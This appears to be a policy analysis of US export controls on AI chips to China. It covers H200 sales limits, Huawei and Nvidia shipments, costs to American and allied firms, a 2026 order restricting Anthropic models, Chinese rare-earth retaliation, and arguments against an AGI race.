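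BIS calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout the rule because a presidential order made that the official term, so the wording does not imply a forecast. The stated reasons are military: better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. BIS did not justify the January rule with a date for AGI either. Politics inside the government may explain the reversals better than changing forecasts do. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported divisions within the administration over chip sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the November rule, credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

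John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the Commerce rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale" to China. That is true of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but the changes BIS listed in November do not include ending sales of the H200.

### The case for selling

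Every chip that Nvidia sells in China helps fund the design of the next one, and may take a sale from Huawei. Huang has said that the controls force American companies to hand Huawei a market worth $50 billion. Huawei also loses customers who would have found faults in its software. Meanwhile, Chinese programmers keep writing for Nvidia's CUDA, and the more code they write for it, the harder it is to switch, an effect known as software lock-in. If this works, China's AI industry will still run on American chips in 2035, Huawei will have had ten years of disappointing sales, and the US government will still be able to threaten to cut off the supply.

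Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television in July 2025 that the United States wanted to sell China enough chips that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack".

This strategy makes sense only if AGI arrives well after 2028. China gets the extra compute within a year or two, but the United States benefits from a weaker Huawei only once Huawei would otherwise have become a serious rival, around 2030 or later according to the production estimates. If AGI arrives in 2028, the United States will have gained almost nothing from lock-in.

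Lock-in may also be weakest on short timelines, because programming is one of the things AI does best. If models become good enough to move a company's code to Huawei's chips cheaply, the lock-in will not last until 2035. Nvidia would still have some advantage, because Huawei's hardware would still be worse.

The argument that chip sales to China fund research depends on whether Nvidia has chips to spare. The Council on Foreign Relations noted in December 2025 that Nvidia could barely keep up with American demand. If Nvidia can sell everything it makes elsewhere, sales to China bring in little extra money and mostly change who gets the chips. The January rule forbids that shift by requiring the exporter to show that no American order will be delayed and no factory capacity diverted. Sales can therefore meet the rule's conditions and fund much new research only if there is spare capacity to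 make older chips.

### The case for denial

Supporters of denial reply that Beijing will pursue self-supply whatever Washington sells, so selling chips gives China compute without making it dependent. China's big chip programs began before the controls, and its conduct after July 2025 also supports their view. Phenomenal World reports that Lutnick's remark angered Chinese officials, who associate foreign-imposed addiction with the nineteenth-century opium trade. The officials quickly told developers not to buy H20s, and a few weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

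The Council on Foreign Relations read the refusal differently, as "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". China was so short of compute that even H20s would have helped, so officials were probably holding out for something better. The following months fit neither account perfectly. *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強* (劉, 2026) reports that Chinese companies need official approval to import the Nvidia chips that American rules allow. Beijing should have let companies buy freely once the H200 was on offer if it had only been bargaining, and should have kept Nvidia out if it had wanted self-supply above all else.

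An approval system lets a government give Nvidia chips to the laboratories that need them most and keep the rest of the market for Huawei. If Beijing uses its approvals this way, selling chips is a poor strategy for the United States, because China gets compute where it is most useful and Huawei keeps its customers. But no published list shows who received approval, so it is a guess that Beijing does this.

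Washington's reversals also weakened the case for dependence. A Chinese company that built its plans around the H20 lost its supply in April 2025 and got it back in July. After that, a sensible buyer would want a second supplier even without pressure from Beijing. Lock-in works best when customers trust the seller to keep selling, but Washington values it because it can threaten to cut them off. Each time it makes that threat, and probably each time it hints at it, customers have another reason to switch suppliers.

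### How much compute the H200 could add

The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. It has faster memory than an H100 but about the same processing power, so one H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent.

In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations found that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the chips equally, each would get 750,000. The world's largest data center at the time, xAI's Colossus, had the equivalent of about 275,000.

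Epoch AI's later figures support the comparison. Three million H200s would make up 77 percent of the total when combined with Huawei's expected output for 2026. They are also about three times what Huawei could make in 2028 with only Chinese memory. This should alarm anyone who expects AGI around 2028, because one year of sales could exceed several years of Chinese production.

The January rule, however, makes three million H200s very unlikely. It caps China's H200s at half the number American customers have received, so American customers would first have to receive six million. By the Council's figures, Nvidia made about 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024. A fifth of the 2025 chips were from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Even if every chip from 2024 and every Hopper chip from 2025 had been an H200 for an American customer, the total would be 2.25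 + 0.9 = 3.15 million, and China could receive about 1.6 million. The real limit should be lower, unless American companies bought a great many H200s in 2026, when they could get better chips.

Even 1.6 million would matter. Suppose again that Chinese companies would buy 4.6 million H100-equivalents a year without controls, and that Huawei makes 880,000.

| H200s sold to China in 2026 | Share of China's potential compute that the controls still remove |
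|---|---|
| None | 4.6 / 5.48 = 84% |
| 1.6 million (generous estimate of the cap) | 3.0 / 5.48 = 55% |
| 3 million (the Council's scenario) | 1.6 / 5.48 = 29% |

These shares ignore smuggled and rented chips, as well as the advantage of Nvidia's software.

### China's market in the first half of 2026

TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives the market research firm IDC's main figures for AI chip shipments in China from January to June. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up from more than 300,000. Alibaba's chip unit had 7 percent of the market and Cambricon 5 percent. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC follows shipped more than they had the year before.

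At that rate Nvidia would ship about 1.4 million chips in China in 2026, less than half of the Council's three million even if all of them were H200s. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC did not say which models Nvidia shipped or whether it had counted the B200 and B300, newer chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. If it did count them, part of Nvidia's 34 percent share came from smuggling and can't be used to judge the effects of legal sales.

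Nvidia's 34 percent share could mean that it has become a minor supplier of compute in China or that it is still the largest, because market shares count a weak chip and a strong one equally. If Huawei's 572,000 chips had the average power that Epoch AI estimates for its 2026 production, they equaled about 340,000 H100s in computing power. If Nvidia's chips were all H20s, they equaled about 100,000 H100s, and Huawei supplied more than three times as much computing power as Nvidia. If they were all H200s, they equaled 678,000 H100s, and Nvidia supplied twice as much as Huawei.

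IDC's chip counts are better evidence about lock-in, because programmers have to write different software for Huawei's chips regardless of their speed. In the first half of 2025, Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million chips in China, up to four times as many as Huawei. A year later, it shipped 1.2 times as many. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) adds that Chinese customers received 1.016 million AI chips that were not graphics processors, the type Nvidia makes. These chips, most of them from Chinese companies, outnumbered graphics processors for the first time in IDC's half-year figures. Developers who want to use most of the new chips in China can therefore no longer write only for CUDA, although many older Nvidia chips are still in use there.

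This looks bad for the selling strategy, but it is not a fair test. Nvidia was never free to sell China whatever it wanted during these months, and the January rule was only two weeks old when the first month ended.

### What the shipments cannot settle

US restrictions and Chinese import policy both reduced Nvidia's sales, so the 44 percent fall does not show how much either one mattered. Legal sales of an American chip can be no larger than the smallest of three numbers:

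legal sales = min(L, A, D),

where L is how many chips Washington licenses, A is how many Beijing lets in, and D is how many Chinese companies want to buy at the asking price. Suppose L is one million, A is 400,000 and D is two million. Nvidia sells 400,000 chips, and if Washington doubles the number of licenses, nothing changes. Now swap L and A. Nvidia still sells 400,000, but this time doubling the licenses doubles its sales. IDC reports only the result, which is the same in both cases.

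The policy conclusion depends on which government is limiting chip sales to China. If Beijing's approvals set the limit, Washington cannot make China dependent on American chips by offering more of them, and looser rules mainly let Chinese officials choose the chips they want. If American licenses set the limit, supporters of selling can reasonably argue that nobody has yet tried their strategy. Monthly figures for American licenses and Chinese approvals would show which limit applied, at least for the H200.

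IDC's comparison with 2025 is also flawed because Nvidia could sell H20s freely for the first three months of that year before losing the right. IDC is therefore comparing a restricted half-year with a partly restricted one.

Huawei's growth is also weak evidence for either side, because Huawei probably sells every AI chip it can make. The Council on Foreign Relations thought Huawei could not make enough of its best chip to meet Chinese demand. If so, its shipments rose because it made more chips, and would have risen about as much if Nvidia had sold twice as many. The shipment figures are consistent with this, since Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier and Huawei shipped at most 270,000 more, filling no more than about half of the gap.

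While Huawei is sold out, allowing or banning H200 sales has little effect on how many customers it has. Nvidia and Huawei are competing for future orders. A ban lets Huawei charge more in the meantime and leads companies to adapt their software to its chips, which will help Huawei once it can make many more of them. The main benefit of selling H200s would therefore come in the 2030s, while China gets the extra compute now.

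### Chips as a chokepoint

Chatham House argues that Biden and Trump both made the mistake of treating advanced chips as a permanent chokepoint that one country can always use to block another's progress in AI. Biden's officials wanted to withhold the chips, while Trump's want to bargain with them. Chatham House thinks this view is out of date because of smuggling, better algorithms and the growing importance of AI adoption, which often relies on smaller models that don't need the best hardware. It adds that Washington's changes of direction make it difficult for US allies to plan.

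This is a serious objection to the selling strategy, because dependence on American chips is only useful if it lasts a long time. It is a weaker objection to denial on short timelines. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 needs the chokepoint to hold for only two more years, which Huawei's small output makes plausible. Chips also still matter when algorithms improve, since a company with both does better than a company with good algorithms alone. If AGI does not arrive until the 2040s, Chatham House is probably right that neither party has a policy that would still work by then.

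Chatham House would add other layers of control, including checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud and limits on what they can run. The November rule goes partway by covering rented chips. But such checks also work best while chips are scarce. A Chinese company that can buy enough H200s or Huawei chips has little need to rent from a data center in Malaysia.

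## What the controls have cost American and allied firms and governments

When the US government blocks a chip sale to China, the seller loses revenue. A few years of lost sales are a small loss if the controls secure a decisive lead in 2028, but if AGI is twenty years away, companies keep losing sales every year, and some of the costs grow the longer the controls last.

### Suppliers that lost Chinese customers

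The most detailed estimate of the cost to American firms uses data mostly from before the chip controls. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines what happened to American suppliers when BIS put one of their Chinese customers on a restricted list, such as the Entity List. It covers 156 suppliers and 250 listings between 2010 and 2022. For each listing, it compares the supplier's share price with the price that general market movements would predict, from ten days before the announcement to twenty days after.

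The shares fell by 2.5 percent relative to that prediction. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all of them together lost about $130 billion. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect for many years ahead, so the $130 billion is an estimate of the total future loss rather than a yearly loss.

Company accounts also show losses. Suppliers whose Chinese customers were put on the lists had 8.6 percent less revenue and 6.6 percent fewer employees than similar exporters whose Chinese customers stayed off them. Their operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level, and banks charged them more for loans. They did not significantly cut capital spending.

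A narrow control can cost suppliers much more than the sales it forbids. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers did not replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States, Europe or allied countries in Asia. They also ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with unlisted Chinese companies than they otherwise would have, and started at least 60 percent fewer new relationships in China. They may have worried that these customers would resell the goods illegally or be listed next.

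*CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a paper on the US Census Bureau's website, found a similar effect after the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014. Affected American firms also exported less of their other products and less to other countries.

The New York Fed's figures have two weaknesses as a guide to the chip controls. First, in their analysis of company accounts, Crosignani and colleagues left out 17 cases in which the first listing of a customer was not the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. Leaving these out could make the average loss look larger, though they report similar but noisier results with the cases included. Second, the study measures the effect of listing particular customers, while the chip controls of October 2022 apply to a whole country and to products that almost everyone soon wanted to buy.

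### Research budgets and Nvidia's lost sales

Lost sales would harm the American lead most if they reduced research. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked for such reductions at the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, using managers' statements to investors to identify those affected by the 2022 controls. The affected companies spent 68 percent more on research in the two years after the controls than in the two years before, while the unaffected companies spent 27 percent more. After Washington restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, affected and unaffected companies both raised research spending by about 30 percent.

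The controls probably did not cause the larger increase in research spending after 2022. They covered AI chips and the tools for making them, so the companies they hit were also the ones that gained most from the AI boom, as CSIS points out. Without the controls, spending might have risen even more. The sample also includes only companies that were in the index in September 2024, so it may leave out some that the controls had badly damaged.

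The two studies conflict less than their conclusions imply. The suppliers in the New York Fed study lost revenue and cut jobs but kept investing, and the CSIS study did not try to measure revenue or jobs. Together, the studies suggest that controls have cost chip companies money but have not so far made them less innovative.

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell H20 chips to China. According to NVIDIA (2025), the company took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments, could not ship another $2.5 billion of orders that quarter, and expected to lose $8 billion in sales the next. It forecast revenue of $45 billion for that next quarter, so the expected loss was about 15 percent of the $53 billion it would otherwise have sold. The charge was so large partly because Nvidia had designed the H20 mainly for China. That August, according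 to Fortune (2025), Nvidia warned investors that it could be shut out of China's data center market entirely. Shares in its Chinese competitor Cambricon rose by almost 16 percent in a day.

Nvidia nevertheless kept growing fast. In the quarter that ended in October 2026, it had revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. The $10.5 billion in H20 sales it lost in 2025 equals about eight days of revenue at that rate. It had forecast revenue of $108 billion for the quarter, assuming no sales of data center processors to China.

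Even with this growth, the controls may have reduced Nvidia's earnings. According to Fierce Sensors, Huang told investors that a $50 billion Chinese market was closed to American industry. But the growth weakens the argument that Nvidia needs Chinese customers to pay for its research. In the same quarter, the company returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, three times its total operating expenses, which include research, so it already had the money to spend more on research. A small supplier that loses its main Chinese customer may not have that money.

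Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study, has debated these costs with CSIS experts Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman. In *Back & Forth 5*, Macchiavelli calls the controls a self-inflicted wound because they reduce American leverage over China. Girishankar and Borman accept that American firms lose sales, but think the right measure is whether they are gaining or losing ground against foreign competitors. On that measure, Nvidia has done well worldwide but badly in China.

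### How American law reaches foreign goods

A Dutch or Taiwanese company may need an American license to sell its own product to China if the product contains American parts. The foreign direct product rule also covers some goods made abroad with American technology, software or machines, even if they contain no American parts. TSMC, for example, makes chips in Taiwan with American tools, so Washington can forbid it to make Huawei's AI chips.

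The license requirement for Americans who help advanced Chinese fabs also covers those who work for foreign companies. The Affiliates Rule extended restrictions on listed companies to firms they own, but Washington later suspended it. Paul Triolo, a consultancy partner and critic of the controls, describes in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* how these rules drew Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea into the dispute. He adds that American companies had to pull their staff out of Chinese fabs and now know much less about China's chip industry.

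American law did not keep all foreign machines out of China, and Chinese companies bought more from ASML after the United States restricted its own suppliers. The Dutch government limited those sales only after years of American pressure. Crosignani and colleagues found more broadly that when BIS listed a Chinese company, the company's existing suppliers outside the United States gained revenue, especially those in allied countries.

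Allies can therefore profit by staying out of American controls. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a study for the think tank ITIF, models an extreme case in which American companies suddenly stop selling any semiconductors to China. The companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year.

| Whose firms take over the sales | Gain in the first year |
|---|---|
| South Korea | $21 billion |
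| European Union | $15 billion |
| Taiwan | $14 billion |
| Japan | $12 billion |
| Mainland China | $9 billion |

American partners gain $62 billion of this, about 80 percent of what American firms lose. The real controls are much narrower than the modeled ones, and foreign companies can't freely replace Nvidia's best chips. But the model shows why Washington wants allies to join. Without them, American firms lose sales and China loses little, but joining means that allied firms give up some of the business that American firms have already given up.

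The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would press allies to restrict more chipmaking tools, which would shift more of the cost onto them. Its supporters want to limit even the older DUV machines that ASML may still sell to China.

### The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

ASML had its best quarter ever in the summer of 2026. Gore-Langton (2026) reported sales of €11.7 billion and a profit of €5 billion, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier, in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*. 蕃新聞's *ASML對陸設備銷售暴增109％ 美國加碼出口管制難阻中國半導體擴產* (2026) reported that ASML's sales to China more than doubled in a single quarter, raising China's share of its equipment sales from 14 to 23 percent.

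ASML expects at least €44 billion in revenue in 2026, about 20 percent of it from China. If the MATCH Act ended all of its business in China, ASML would lose about €9 billion a year. ASML expects its total revenue to grow by roughly €12 billion in 2026, so it would have grown even without China. But the AI boom mostly raises demand for EUV machines, which ASML already can't sell to China. EUV sales are growing by over 45 percent and the rest of its machine business by 20 percent, so the act would reduce sales in the slower-growing part of the company.

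ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters that the MATCH Act would also speed up China's development of rival machines, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times that cites Reuters. *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (财新网, 2026) quotes ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, as saying that Chinese toolmakers had made little progress and lacked motivation. He thinks their motivation will stay weak as long as Chinese fabs can buy from ASML.

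ASML profits if governments believe this. But the claim fits what Chinese fabs did before the controls, when they avoided untested Chinese machines because they could get better ones. Investors also worry about Chinese competition. 虎嗅网's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) reports that rumors of a Chinese DUV breakthrough in July made toolmakers' shares fall sharply.

The early equipment controls may have increased Japanese sales to China for a while. CSIS found that Tokyo Electron and Advantest, Japan's two largest makers of chip equipment, grew faster in China than elsewhere up to 2024. So did ASML and the three largest American toolmakers. The likely reason is that Chinese fabs were stockpiling before the next round of controls. A fab that buys a machine in 2023 instead of 2026 raises sales in one year and lowers them in another, so these figures understate what the controls cost the firms. ASML's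 recovery in China suggests that stockpiling did not depress its sales there for long.

South Korea's main loss is the Chinese market for high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung dominate the world market, and the American rules of December 2024 apply to their products too. While memory is scarce, the ban probably costs them little, because AI companies elsewhere will buy the chips that Chinese companies can't.

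The ban would cost the Korean firms more in a slump, when they would have unsold memory. Investors' confidence in the boom can change quickly. On October 13, 2026, Samsung's shares fell 7.4 percent and SK Hynix's 10.1 percent, according to 虎嗅网. SK Hynix's percentage drop was four times the average drop over a listing for American suppliers in the New York Fed study.

### Losing access to American chips and models

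Some American controls have limited what friendly countries can buy. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted only 18 countries from its import caps. NATO has 32 members, so at least 13 of America's NATO allies were subject to the caps. Companies never had to comply with the rule, so it did those allies little direct harm, but their governments learned that Washington was willing to ration their computing power.

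The November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies had effects within two weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver servers already on order. Some operators that had rented out data centers to Chinese companies are reportedly looking for buyers for their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused lending to such projects. Operators may recover much of their money, since chips are scarce. But because the rule exempts American companies working in these countries, local operators may lose business to American ones that can still get chips.

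The restriction on AI models surprised allies most. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, apparently because they could hack well. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone. They came back on July 1, after Washington withdrew the order. Lawfare points out that the order stopped sales everywhere, whereas a chip control reduces sales to China.

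Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that under the order, businesses and government users in allied countries that don't make such models lost access to them without warning and without any legal claim to compensation. They add that Washington could switch off part of an ally's defenses overnight if its hospitals and power companies come to rely on American models to find and fix security flaws.

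Few allies can solve this by building their own models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power for such models. At those rates, a country that could pay for the best training run today would need between 32 (2^5) and about 525 (3.5^5) times as much money to do the same in five years.

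Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend cheaper protection, including guarantees of access, shared regional computing centers and downloadable models, which allies can run on their own hardware and nobody can switch off remotely. But the leading downloadable models come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, so an order issued in the name of American security gave allies a reason to use Chinese AI. That also works against the administration's aim of building the world's largest AI ecosystem. It is too early to say how many customers switched because of the 19-day interruption.

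### Costs that end and costs that grow

Some costs should disappear when Washington lifts a control, but others remain because customers and competitors have changed in the meantime.

| Cost | If Washington lifts the control | If the control lasts for decades |
|---|---|---|
| Unsold stock, such as Nvidia's H20s | The company has already paid, though it may sell some of the stock | It does not grow |
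| Lost sales | They can resume, if the buyers and their government want them to | They add up every year |
| Customers who have moved to another supplier | Many stay away | Their number grows |
| New rival suppliers | They stay in business | They improve and start exporting |
| Allies' efforts to depend less on American technology | The equipment and habits remain | Each new surprise adds to them |

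Suppose a company sells China $10 billion of equipment a year until a ban stops it, and each year a tenth of the remaining customers adopt another supplier for good. After T years, the permanently lost share is

1 − 0.9^T.

If the ban ends after three years, the company has lost $30 billion in sales and 27 percent of its customers. After twenty years it has lost $200 billion and 88 percent of its customers, so lifting the ban barely helps. The 10 percent annual loss of customers is invented, and satellite buyers after 1999 left much faster because they had good European alternatives. But at any steady rate of loss, permanent losses matter more the longer the controls last.

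Nvidia has found that sales may not return even after Washington allows them. By May 2026, BIS had cleared H200 sales to more than ten Chinese companies. Beijing had still not approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026), so Chinese policy was then holding back these sales more than American policy was. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in China in the first half of the year, which is hard to reconcile with the stalled H200 imports unless many of the chips were older models or arrived unofficially.

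Older controls also suggest that a ban can strengthen foreign competitors. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of certain civilian goods with military uses. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the restricted goods with goods that narrowly escaped the rule. Chinese firms affected by the rule raised their research spending by 49 percent and their patenting by 41 percent. Patents don't necessarily lead to working products, and EUV machines are much harder to copy than most of what the 2007 rule covered. Still, the finding makes it more likely that export controls have strengthened China's research drive.

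Triolo thinks this harm has already happened, and says Chinese toolmakers now compete with American ones outside China. The sales figures don't yet show much damage to the leading firms. ASML's machines are sold out for years, and Chinese companies made only about 3 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment in 2023, according to CSIS. If Triolo is right, the damage will show up mainly in the 2030s, after people with short timelines expect AGI to arrive.

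### What the money buys if AGI is decades away

If AGI arrives in 2045, the sales Nvidia lost in the 2020s will have had little effect on who builds it first, so they were worth losing only if the controls brought other benefits in the meantime. Huang's $50 billion figure gives a rough upper limit on the annual cost of the chip ban. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 percent, those sales would bring in $37.5 billion a year before tax, or about 4 percent of an American defense budget of close to $1 trillion. Over twenty years, that comes to $750 billion. The true cost is much lower while Nvidia can sell nearly everything it makes to other customers, and higher if the controls create a competitor that takes Nvidia's sales in other markets.

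It is hard to judge whether the military benefit is worth that much. Girishankar and Borman, in their reply to Macchiavelli, say that export controls have made it harder for Russia to build precision missiles since 2022, by raising its costs and forcing it to use worse parts. This benefit has nothing to do with AGI. It is also weak evidence for the value of controls on AI chips, because a missile doesn't need an H200, and Russia still gets some chips through China.

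Triolo objects that no military is known to have gained a decisive capability from generative AI, and that the government never did a cost-benefit analysis of the October 2022 controls. "Decisive" is a high standard, since governments pay for many weapons that give only a modest advantage. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's coding agent to attack about thirty organizations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, so AI is already useful to Chinese intelligence. But the attackers used an American model, so keeping chips out of China would not have stopped them.

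The existing equipment controls seem to offer the most benefit for their cost if AGI is far away. The toolmakers have kept growing, and worse machines limit the chips available to every Chinese weapons program each year. The MATCH Act's limits on older machines are harder to justify on that timeline. They would put up to €9 billion of ASML's annual sales at risk and give Chinese toolmakers the customers they lack, and China would probably have its own machines by 2045 anyway. If AGI arrives in the mid-2030s, the MATCH Act's limits could be very valuable.

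Some of the costs were probably wasted no matter when AGI arrives. Washington blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge over a block that lasted about three months, too short to make much difference to Chinese AI. The June order on Anthropic's models cut off American and allied security teams along with everyone else. It showed that the government can stop the distribution of a model within days, which could be valuable if a more dangerous one appears. But the government could have kept that power and still exempted close allies or given them notice.

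Allied trust matters most if the controls have to last a long time. The United States can ban Nvidia's sales by itself, but it needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to keep chipmaking machines out of China. Those governments would have to go on blocking profitable sales for decades, and they are less likely to do so if they expect Washington to cut them off as well.

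## Retaliation and the risk of escalation between the United States and China

China can answer American export controls with its own. It does more than 90 percent of the world's rare-earth refining, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Some of these 17 metals go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China is also the main source of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers need for radar, night-vision devices and high-speed chips.

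| Date | American or allied step | Chinese step | Evidence that one caused the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Chip and equipment controls of October 2022; Dutch equipment limits of June 30, 2023 | Export licenses for gallium and germanium | Inference; officially aimed at no country |
| October 2023 | Tighter chip and equipment controls | Limits on high-grade graphite | Inference from timing |
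| December 2024 | Controls on memory and equipment | Ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony | Strong inference; it came a day later and named only the United States |
| April 2025 | New tariffs, then a license requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Export licenses for seven rare earths and their magnets | Weak for chips; the tariffs came first and the H20 rule came afterwards |
| September and October 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Much broader rare-earth controls, covering some goods made abroad | Official statement |
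| November 2025 | One-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule | One-year suspension of the October controls | Statements from the American side |
| June 2026 | Longer Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies" | Export controls on ten American firms | Press reports of retaliation, but not for a chip rule |
| November 2026 | Rule on overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies | Threat of countermeasures | Official statement; no countermeasure reported by early December |

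### Documented and inferred retaliation

The best evidence comes from the autumn of 2025. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), a spokesman for China's Ministry of Commerce presented its October export controls partly as a response to the U.S. Affiliates Rule, which covers subsidiaries of listed companies. The ministry also complained that Washington had introduced several restrictions within 20 days of trade talks in Madrid.

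The two governments then traded suspensions of their controls. In an interview that Kharon quotes, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington was suspending its rule "in return for" the suspension of China's rare-earth licensing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists both suspensions.

The earlier links are less certain. In July 2023 a Chinese official said the gallium and germanium licenses did not target any specific country, Global Times reported. But Oman Observer's *China's chipmaking export curbs 'just a start'* quotes Wei Jianguo, a former vice commerce minister who no longer spoke for the government, warning that countermeasures would escalate if restrictions on Chinese technology continued. In December 2024, MOFCOM (2024) gave national security and nonproliferation as its reasons for the ban on gallium, germanium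 and antimony. But CSIS's *China Imposes Its Most Stringent Critical Minerals Export Restrictions Yet* calls it the first Chinese mineral restriction imposed in direct response to technology controls, and the timing makes that connection hard to doubt.

Triolo argues that the American controls pushed Beijing into building a complete export control system of its own, including rules on foreign-made goods that mirror Washington's. The April 2025 licenses only partly fit this account, because they came two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. Beijing may have built the system in response to the chip controls but used it that April in response to the tariffs.

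Some of China's export restrictions have hurt much more than others. CSIS cites a US Geological Survey estimate that a total ban on gallium and germanium could cost the American economy $3.4 billion, about 0.01 percent of a year's output. The United States had received neither metal from China in the year before the ban, so the ban changed little. The restrictions on rare earths are more serious. China still requires case-by-case licenses for seven of them, including the dysprosium and terbium used in high-performance magnets. Triolo expects replacing these supplies to take many years, and thinks the dependence will constrain American policy toward China for a decade.

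China has not always retaliated. When Washington closed some loopholes in the chip rules in mid-2026, the Chinese response reported in Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026) was only a protest. Later that month, China restricted exports to ten American firms, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials, because of the Pentagon's list. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* describes the restrictions as largely symbolic for magnet exports but a threat to American efforts to build a rare-earth industry.

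Beijing was also restrained in November. On November 9 it extended its suspension of the October 2025 controls, but only until January 10, 2027. A week later the US Commerce Department announced the rule on overseas data centers. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States were to "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Two days after that, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and got on very well but did not settle their disputes over chips, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). On December 1 the ministry was still complaining about export controls, according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026).

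This may mean that Beijing cares more about the truce than about the rule. But it is too early to tell, because China took nine months to follow the October 2022 controls with limits on gallium, and both the truce and the suspension expire in January.

### How race framing could raise the danger

Mineral restrictions are a costly but familiar form of retaliation. A race to AGI could lead to something worse if each government believes the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* points out that nobody will know exactly how close a rival is. Each side may therefore see a huge data center or a secret project as a bid for dominance, and consider attacking it with malware or missiles. If Beijing thought American companies were about to reach AGI, it might also move against Taiwan, a danger that Thompson raised too.

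No government is known to have attacked a data center to stop a rival's AGI, and China has not moved against Taiwan because of AI, so this part of the case against racing is theoretical. It is still a reason for caution, because the people who most fear a rival's AGI are also the most likely to act on an ambiguous warning.

Racing could also make the technology itself less safe. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), address the view that it is in a powerful country's own interest to speed up AI development so as to reach AGI first. They make three arguments against it:

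- **Racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit.** It raises the risk of AI catastrophe and nuclear instability, and leaves safety researchers too little time to do useful work.
- **The prize may be smaller.** Reaching AGI first may not allow the winner to dominate everyone else completely.
- **There are alternatives.** Cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, could bring most of the benefits with much less risk.

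The conclusion depends mostly on the last argument. If China would cheat on any agreement and the United States could not detect it, running a dangerous race might still be better than losing it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue against speeding up AI development at home, which is different from slowing down a rival. A government could refuse to sell China chips and still make its own companies move carefully.

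In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) argues that removing safety rules to gain speed in the AI race makes sense only if a lead lasts, safety rules slow innovation a lot, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall. Abiri rejects all three assumptions because the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, good rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty, and unregulated AI makes cyberattacks and biological weapons easier for everyone.

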